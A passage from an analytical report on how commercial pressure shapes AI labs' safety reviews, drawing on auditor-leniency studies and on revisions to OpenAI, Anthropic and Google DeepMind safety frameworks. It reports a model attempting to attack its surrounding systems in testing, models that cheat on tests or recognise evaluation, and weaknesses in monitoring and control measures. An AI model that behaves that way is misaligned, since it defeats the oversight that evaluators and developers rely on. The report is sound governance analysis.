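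The comparison holds only if managers can cut safety work without investors or customers soon noticing, which seems likely. Caskey and Ozel argue that injuries are easy to neglect because their costs are indirect and arrive late, and the same is true of a weak test for a rare catastrophe. Factory managers see their injury rate every year, but a lab might cut such a test for years before anything went wrong. Researchers would also need to show that the people under pressure to meet the forecast can influence the review. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final launch decision, so the company would meet that condition if it had to satisfy public investors.

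Labs preparing to go public may behave differently. UCLA Anderson Review describes research from 2020 showing that worker safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought and delisted public companies. One likely reason is that the new owners wanted a clean record before reselling the company. A lab planning to sell shares would likewise want to avoid a public accident, and it has to describe its risks to investors. These pressures favour precautions against failures that would make headlines in the months before the sale, but it is less clear that they favour precautions against dangers that would appear years later.

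Factors like those that reduced injuries might also help at AI labs. Government customers could refuse to buy from labs with poor safety records, and insurers could charge more to labs with weak safeguards. Both would make neglecting safety expensive within a year or so, soon enough for a manager under quarterly pressure to take the cost into account.

### Vehicle inspectors who need repeat business

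In New York State, licensed private businesses, mostly repair shops, test car emissions at a price fixed by the state. The shops can't compete on price, and drivers most want their cars to pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, and a loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars a year in repairs.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010, counting each station's rivals within 0.2 miles. One more rival raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after allowing for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Because about 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed got through because of the extra rival. The first rival had about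 three times the average effect.

The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase them by disconnecting the battery, but the computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 can pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with at most one, so this works better on older cars. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around.

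Nobody saw the mechanics cheating, and stations do not choose their locations at random. A busy shop without rivals might have no time to help customers fix small faults, though that explanation does not fit well with the difference between old and new cars. Other research suggests that manipulation is common. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

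Most of the mechanics earned an hourly wage, so they had little to gain personally from leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new workplace. Leniency seems to have been a shop routine that new employees picked up.

The study bears on the fifth mechanism, reviewers who depend on those they review. An AI lab that can choose among several outside evaluators is like a driver with several garages nearby. Evaluators also depend on labs for access, and there are so few labs that losing one would hurt an evaluator far more than losing one driver would hurt a garage. The result carries over only if evaluators have some judgement to exercise, such as how hard to push a model before concluding that it is safe, and expect a harsh finding to lose them work. But an evaluator's reputation could be ruined by a lenient report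 that later proves wrong, whereas a garage's reputation for leniency doesn't put off drivers who want a pass.

New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. This raises a concern about proposals to create many new AI auditors quickly. Brundage and colleagues, who want rapid growth, also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that labs can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They recommend urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the labs.

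Bond ratings are another example. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), whose work Bennett and colleagues discuss, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

The inspection data also cover 442 New York stations that city governments, universities and utilities ran for their own vehicles. These stations did not become more lenient when they had competitors nearby. Where there were no other stations nearby, their pass rate was about 4.3 percentage points lower than that of similar stations open to the public, after the same adjustments for the cars. Their vehicles may have been used more heavily, but a city also gains little from passing a faulty van that it will have to repair anyway. An AI lab that passes its own model gets to launch a product, so the comparison is less reassuring about labs testing their own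 models than it might seem.

### The Gujarat experiment

The studies above all compare groups that already differed. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator.

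The researchers changed this for some of the plants. Each auditor was chosen by lottery and received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team returned to some plants to check the auditor's readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

In ordinary data, a researcher who found that independent auditors reported more pollution would not know why. Perhaps they were more honest, or perhaps dirtier plants had to use them. The experiment separates these explanations in four steps:

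1. The researchers started with 473 plants that all had to have audits, and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.
2. Because the assignment was random, plants that were dirtier or had less honest managers were about equally likely to end up in either group. This also applies to differences that nobody measured.
3. Anything else that happened during the experiment, such as a change in fuel prices, affected both groups in the same way.
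4. Independent staff took their own readings at plants in both groups, which gave the researchers something to compare the auditors' figures with.

Any difference between the groups too large to be chance must then come from the new system. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust in the smoke), while independent readings showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

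The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fund, the checks or the bonus for accuracy. A lab or regulator that copied only the central fund, for example, could not be sure of the same result.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence that reviewers are lenient because the reviewed party chooses and pays them. A similar scheme for AI would collect money from all the labs, assign evaluators by lottery, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. By contrast, OpenAI chose the four organisations for its embedded assessments.

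The scheme would be easiest to copy for automated tests with a fixed score, because a second team can rerun them. Whether a set of safeguards is good enough is a matter of judgement, so two honest evaluators might disagree without either being provably wrong. A lottery also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and frontier AI has few. The plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could punish them. If no regulator or board is willing to act on the results, accurate evaluations of a model might inform outsiders without changing the decision to launch it.

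### Why nobody has done this for AI labs

There seems to be no comparable study of AI developers, and one obstacle is the small number of releases. Suppose 15% of models with rushed reviews and 5% of other models had a serious problem, as in the corrected drug figures. A researcher would need about 140 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The leading labs have released far fewer major models than that, and outsiders often can't tell which reviews were rushed.

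Experiments inside a lab would need fewer launches. A lab could hide known faults in a Safeguards Report and give it to two groups of reviewers, one with two days to read it and the other with two weeks. It could also tell half the reviewers that the launch date had already been announced. Comparing the number of faults each group found would show whether deadlines affect the people who do this work, though reviewers who knew that nothing would launch might find it easier to object.

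## What the labs' safety frameworks require and how they have been rewritten

AI labs date their safety frameworks, and some keep the old versions online, so outsiders can see how a lab's promises changed and when. This makes the frameworks useful evidence on whether labs rewrite requirements to fit what they can meet, though they rarely show who asked for a change.

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three leading labs. It found that all three set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were inadequate, and that all three allowed for updates as the developers learned more about the risks.

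### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sets thresholds for a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and would be immediate or irreversible.

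OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it makes an existing danger much worse and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not quantify "many" or "hardened", so someone has to judge whether test results meet either description.

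OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra became the first model to go through this process at the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model exceeds the test, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

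OpenAI then assessed whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI added software that looks for misuse and limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. It also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding systems when given a very hard task. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough and released Astra on 3 September.

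Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose a measure for each safeguard and a score it must reach. *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5% but no required score, so readers cannot tell whether Astra passed a standard set in advance or whether OpenAI judged the result acceptable afterwards.

OpenAI's rule that development must halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards can be read in two ways. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out Critical abilities, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On a strict reading, all work should have stopped, because OpenAI was still defining some of those controls in the following weeks. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that the work it allowed to continue already met the new controls.

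### Why labs say they "cannot rule out" a danger

Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so even many failed attacks can't prove that it is below a threshold. This uncertainty matters more as models approach a threshold, and OpenAI began to plan around it. In December 2025 the company said it was assuming new models could reach High, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). In February 2026 it launched the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. The Astra announcement in August applied the same reasoning to Critical.

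This changes the burden of proof. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A lab that adds safeguards only when the chance exceeds 50% would not add them, but a lab that adds them unless the chance is below 5% would. The rule also affects whether staff want to keep testing. Under the first rule, more tests can only bring the team new duties, so a team in a hurry would prefer to stop, whereas under the second, more testing is the only way to avoid those duties.

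The change protects against the pattern at NASA, where engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, but it covers only how a model is classified. Once a lab has assumed that a model is dangerous, someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and pressure to launch can affect that decision instead.

It is also easier for a lab to assume, when in doubt, that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences are mild. Executives would have a much stronger reason to look for evidence that the model was still below the threshold if crossing it meant stopping indefinitely than if it meant several weeks of extra security work. A rule with milder consequences could therefore make labs more honest about what their models can do, although it would also let them release models that a stricter rule would have stopped.

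### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

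Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes as public goals that the company grades. The policy also requires Anthropic to write Risk Reports and sets rules for how outside reviewers are chosen and what access they get.

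Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. According to a summary of the announcement in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the capability thresholds were less clear than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements of the higher safety levels.

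Blurry thresholds don't explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. They are a good reason to redraft a rule, because people will argue about whether a duty applies if nobody can say whether a model has reached the level that triggers it. But Anthropic could have written clearer thresholds, or promised to pause whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed one.

The difficulty of one lab meeting the higher levels alone explains the change better, and by giving this reason Anthropic comes close to admitting that it fitted the rule to what it could deliver. There is a safety argument for doing so, because if a careful lab stops while careless rivals carry on, the careful lab loses its influence and the public may be no safer. But that argument was already available when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause becomes harder to keep as models approach the threshold.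 Anthropic may have learned how hard the safeguards were to build, or it may have found the pledge too burdensome once it might have to keep it, and both could easily be true.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) A spokesperson told Mills that delays to pretraining had allowed more security work. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Its leaders now have more freedom to decide, so whether it pauses depends more on the pressures they face at the time.

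### OpenAI's 2025 revision and the rival-release clause

Under its first Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI rated models' risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical and planned to release only those rated Medium or Low, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight* reported. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a model rated High if its safeguards are adequate, and in September 2026 the company released a model rated Critical.

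Some of this apparently large loosening is a change in what the ratings measure. The 2023 rule used a model's rating after safeguards had reduced the risk, while the 2025 version rates the model's ability first and then judges the safeguards separately. A model that could help make a weapon but reliably refuses might have been rated "medium" under the old system and "High with sufficient safeguards" under the new one. Separating the two judgements is arguably better drafting, because readers can see both how dangerous the ability is and how much the lab relies on the safeguards.

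One of OpenAI's reasons for the revision was that it could now release better models more often, so it needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". The company openly adapted its review to its release schedule. Automated tests may be the only practical way to check frequent releases, and OpenAI kept the option of deeper investigations, but it could also have released models less often.

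In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. It said persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and moved the subject to its usage policies and other rules. Fortune (2025) noted that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive, though this isn't always harmful. In one study, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The explicit criteria first appeared in this revision, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dropped persuasion because it failed the criteria or wrote the criteria to exclude it.

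Critics paid most attention to what OpenAI would do if a rival were less careful. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI can change its safeguards only in the relevant area of capability, and it must share information showing that they are still stronger than the rival's.

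The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model gives anyone instructions for attacking a power grid, withholding those instructions won't stop many attackers.

The conditions limit how far the clause can lower standards, but standards could still fall. Suppose three labs each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them releases a model that blocks only 60%. The other two could drop to 65% and still be more protective than their rival. Each would have to conclude that its change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but the labs make that judgement themselves. The least careful lab could then set the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

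Under a less noticed passage in OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The passage does not require public acknowledgement, and OpenAI does not explain how it relates to the rival-release clause. A reviewer could therefore take a rival's weak safeguards into account without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

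Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, with earlier warning levels that lead to a response plan, which the company's governance bodies review. The February 2025 version presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind's adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Google DeepMind could cite the absence of an industry standard without any such release. The company reasonably argues that some protections work only if every lab uses them, but its wording makes it hard to tell what would break the promise.

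The clause did not lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards for Astra. The company announced stricter ones in August and September 2026 and did not cite any rival's behaviour as a reason to relax them.

### OpenAI's new rules since August 2026

When OpenAI announced its latest revision of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, most of the text dated from 2023, according to Constantin. The company cited the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still describing the update as future work eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level.

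Some new requirements applied immediately. OpenAI had previously monitored employees' use of its most capable models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these the most dangerous. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers check each piece of text as the model produces it, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

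Under this routine, staff should stop if they are still unsure, so nobody on the night shift has to persuade a manager that stopping is justified. The routine might still weaken with use. If most alerts are false, staff may learn to dismiss them quickly, much as NASA's engineers grew used to eroded seals.

The new security rules also barred people from continuing their training runs until they met the requirements, "as long as it takes", OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Researchers who want their computing power back now have a reason to help with security, and also to argue that their work already meets the standard.

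On 28 September, OpenAI proposed applying the existing idea of a safety case at an earlier stage, before a large reinforcement learning run starts or continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed test environment may not be safe with internet access.

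The procedure has several steps, described in Chinese by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team explains how it will encourage good behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Someone else on the staff writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
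4. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

The senior person responsible for a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews. This would give managers a formal reason to reward careful work, which addresses one of the incentives that favour launching. It could also encourage them to hide problems, if a run with no reported incidents looks better in a review than one with several.

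The dissent report resembles the role of official critic, which Kroll and colleagues found had little effect when others treated it as a formality. The report is more promising because the training team has to reply, which leaves a record, and because the leaders with vetoes can read both sides. But those leaders include the chief scientist and heads of research, who are also responsible for making models more capable. Outsiders could not judge whether the process worked unless OpenAI published how often anyone used a veto.

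The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. By 18 November OpenAI had said in a post that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also said that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than the 2025 rule that the group reviews the test results for every covered model. The wording may just be loose, since the new reviews cover more stages than the old ones.

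Written rules also depend on people to carry them out. The 2023 framework set up a Preparedness team, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### A proposal for shared limits

In late November OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for all leading developers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively, and that common standards would let labs be careful without falling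 behind. The proposal addresses the same problem as the rival-release clause, but it would hold careless rivals to the same standard instead of lowering OpenAI's own safeguards in response.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives each correct piece of a text probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

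exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. One that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity stays informative for longer than ExploitBench as models improve, but it does not directly measure anything dangerous. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a shared limit on perplexity while making its model much more capable in other ways. OpenAI proposes using other tests as well, and it left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

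### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of the labs' written rules. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Each total combines 65 weighted scores, and the researchers published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score. They also calculated that a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall.

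| Area | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for low governance scores, because companies can borrow these arrangements from older industries without any scientific advance. Analysing the risks of new AI systems is a harder technical problem, and even the best practices combined reached only 39%.

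Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" can loosen its standard without editing the document, so the change is hard to detect. Everyone could see the change if a company had promised to keep the chance of a disaster below one in 10,000 and later raised that limit to one in 1,000.

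The scores are limited because the researchers checked whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and some of the scoring was subjective. They also used older industries as a model, and those industries had decades to develop their rules. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0, which removed a firm commitment but added public reports and outside review, so it is hard to guess how the new version would change the total.

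The researchers concluded that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They recommended that companies publish a log of changes with the reasons for each, because outsiders otherwise can't distinguish sensible adaptation from weakening. OpenAI included a change log in its 2025 framework. Anthropic links to redlines, copies that mark each edit, for several smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0. That rewrite may have been too extensive for a redline to help readers.

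New laws give labs another reason to be careful about what they write in their safety frameworks. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, so a lab has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in a document with less legal force. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law and, OpenAI says, may define catastrophic risk differently. Having separate documents also lets the company update its own rules without waiting for the law to change. There is no evidence that OpenAI separated them to limit the legal force of its promises.

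### What the timing of revisions can prove

If labs change their rules to get a particular model released, revisions should come shortly before launches. Many of them do.

| Revision | Date | Nearby launch by the same lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | Revision 7 days before |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (general release), 5 February 2025 | Revision 1 day before |
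| Anthropic, version 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Revision 35 days after |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | Revision 1 day before |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | Revision 8 days before |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Revision 57 days before |
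| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Revision 19 days after |
| OpenAI, new training requirements | 18 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Revision 16 days before |
| OpenAI, safety-case guidelines | 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Revision 25 days after |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because labs launch models so often that almost any date is close to a launch. Frequent revisions also make it more likely that the two will fall close together by chance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four revisions after version 3.0, dated 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, which are at most 43 days apart. Any model that Anthropic launched between 2 April and 8 July would therefore have come out within 21 days of a revision, even if the company had picked the launch date at random.

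A revision made close to a release may also have an innocent explanation. Staff discover unclear rules and tests that no longer work while preparing a powerful model for release, so they have good reason to correct the framework then. The timing test that Barkett and colleagues suggest doesn't settle the question for version 3.0 either. OpenAI released a model that same February, but Anthropic would have struggled to find a month without a rival's launch.

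The dates of the changes can rule out some explanations for them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause months before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have been the reason. OpenAI tightened its rules within weeks of the incident and delayed parts of Astra's development to meet them. Learning from the incident explains this better than an attempt to make the launch easier.

Writing stricter standards made the work more expensive, but it also allowed the company to resume work and release Astra less than four weeks after first saying that the model might be Critical. To find out whether safety staff or the launch schedule determined how strict the standards were, an investigator would need the earlier drafts and the objections to them.

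## The record of testing times, safety reports and withheld releases

Labs specify in their safety frameworks which tests a model must go through, but seldom how long the tests should take. Outsiders can partly work out how long testing takes from what testers tell journalists, the dates on system cards, and several pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the second half of 2026. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, so it is hard to tell whether other labs test for longer or just have fewer leaks.

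### How long testers had

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. The Washington Post reported that before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed its main tests for catastrophic risks into one week and invited staff to the launch party before the testers had finished. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted the schedule was tight.

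The best-known report concerns o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Days before the launch, the Financial Times wrote that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When o3 came out, the evaluator METR reported that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort would have drawn out better performance.

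OpenAI rejected a similar suspicion about GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model came out soon after Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition, but OpenAI executives told Fortune (2025) that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were again getting far less time, but it did not name the models.

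| Model | Time for testing | Who says so | The lab's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months | Financial Times; OpenAI gave the same figure for its safety work | None needed |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for the main tests of catastrophic risk | Washington Post | OpenAI cut no corners, but the launch was stressful for staff |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days for some testers | Financial Times; METR called its own time relatively short | Automated tests are more efficient, and OpenAI balances speed with thoroughness |
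| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Several weeks for selected customers; unknown for safety testers | OpenAI executives, in Fortune | OpenAI had worked on the model for many months |
| Unnamed models (mid-2026) | In some cases days instead of weeks | Some testers, in Axios | None reported |

Testing time fell by less than the drop from six months to a few days suggests. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it alternated between testing the model and training it to behave better. The six months therefore include time spent fixing problems, while the later figures mostly cover the tests alone. But some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months, according to a GPT-4 tester quoted in the Financial Times.

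The customers in OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.2 were judging how well the model worked. Their assessments show that OpenAI had a working model weeks before the launch, but not that anyone used those weeks to look for dangers. By OpenAI's own dates, the company already had a few days of test results for Astra on 7 August 2026 and released it on 3 September, so its staff had the model for at least four weeks before then.

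Everyone who complained about haste chose to speak to a journalist. Testers who had plenty of time had no complaint to report, so these accounts can't show how common short tests are. The figure for o3 is probably right for some testers, though, because OpenAI defended the shorter process and did not deny it, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

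### Which tests a short schedule leaves out

OpenAI defends its short testing times by pointing to automation. A short test is not always worse, because a lab can run thousands of automated questions overnight, and a team that has tested several similar models knows where to look. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

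Some tests don't get much faster this way. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a lab can fine-tune it, which means training a copy further on specialised material. This takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released before o3, mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning but gives no such result for newer models.

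If deadlines shorten review, labs should drop the slowest tests first, and this report is consistent with that. It doesn't prove that a deadline was the cause, because OpenAI may have thought these tests too expensive or unnecessary. The company replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint lets outside testers start earlier, which can lengthen the reported testing time. But if the model then changes in a way that matters, the testers will have spent those extra weeks on a version that customers never used.

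### What else limits outside testers

Outside testers usually access an unreleased model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Axios reports that testers often share one API connection and that the lab limits how many requests it accepts. Testers can therefore reach the limit long before finishing their planned tests.

Suppose a connection accepts 1,000 requests an hour, five groups share it equally, and one attempt at a long task takes 200 requests. Each group can make one attempt an hour, or 120 in five days. If a model does something dangerous in a proportion p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

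1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If something happens once in 200 attempts on average, a group of testers has a 45% chance of seeing it in five days and a 92% chance in three weeks. The group could reach 92% in five days if the lab allowed about four times as many attempts per day. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how much testing was possible unless the lab also publishes how many attempts the testers could make.

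Difficult tests are expensive too. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He told Axios that he would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before computing costs. OpenAI avoided this expense when it rebuilt ExploitBench from 20 flaws that were already public, but such a test becomes less useful as later models train on the published details.

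Extra testing time does not solve every problem. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that models increasingly cheat in tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test could keep doing so through six months of testing.

Chan said the short schedules, limited access and high costs all arise because labs let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he added. Evaluators have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors whom the polluting plants chose and paid. Nobody has shown that an AI evaluator softened a finding for this reason, but labs can control how much time and access evaluators get.

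METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed.

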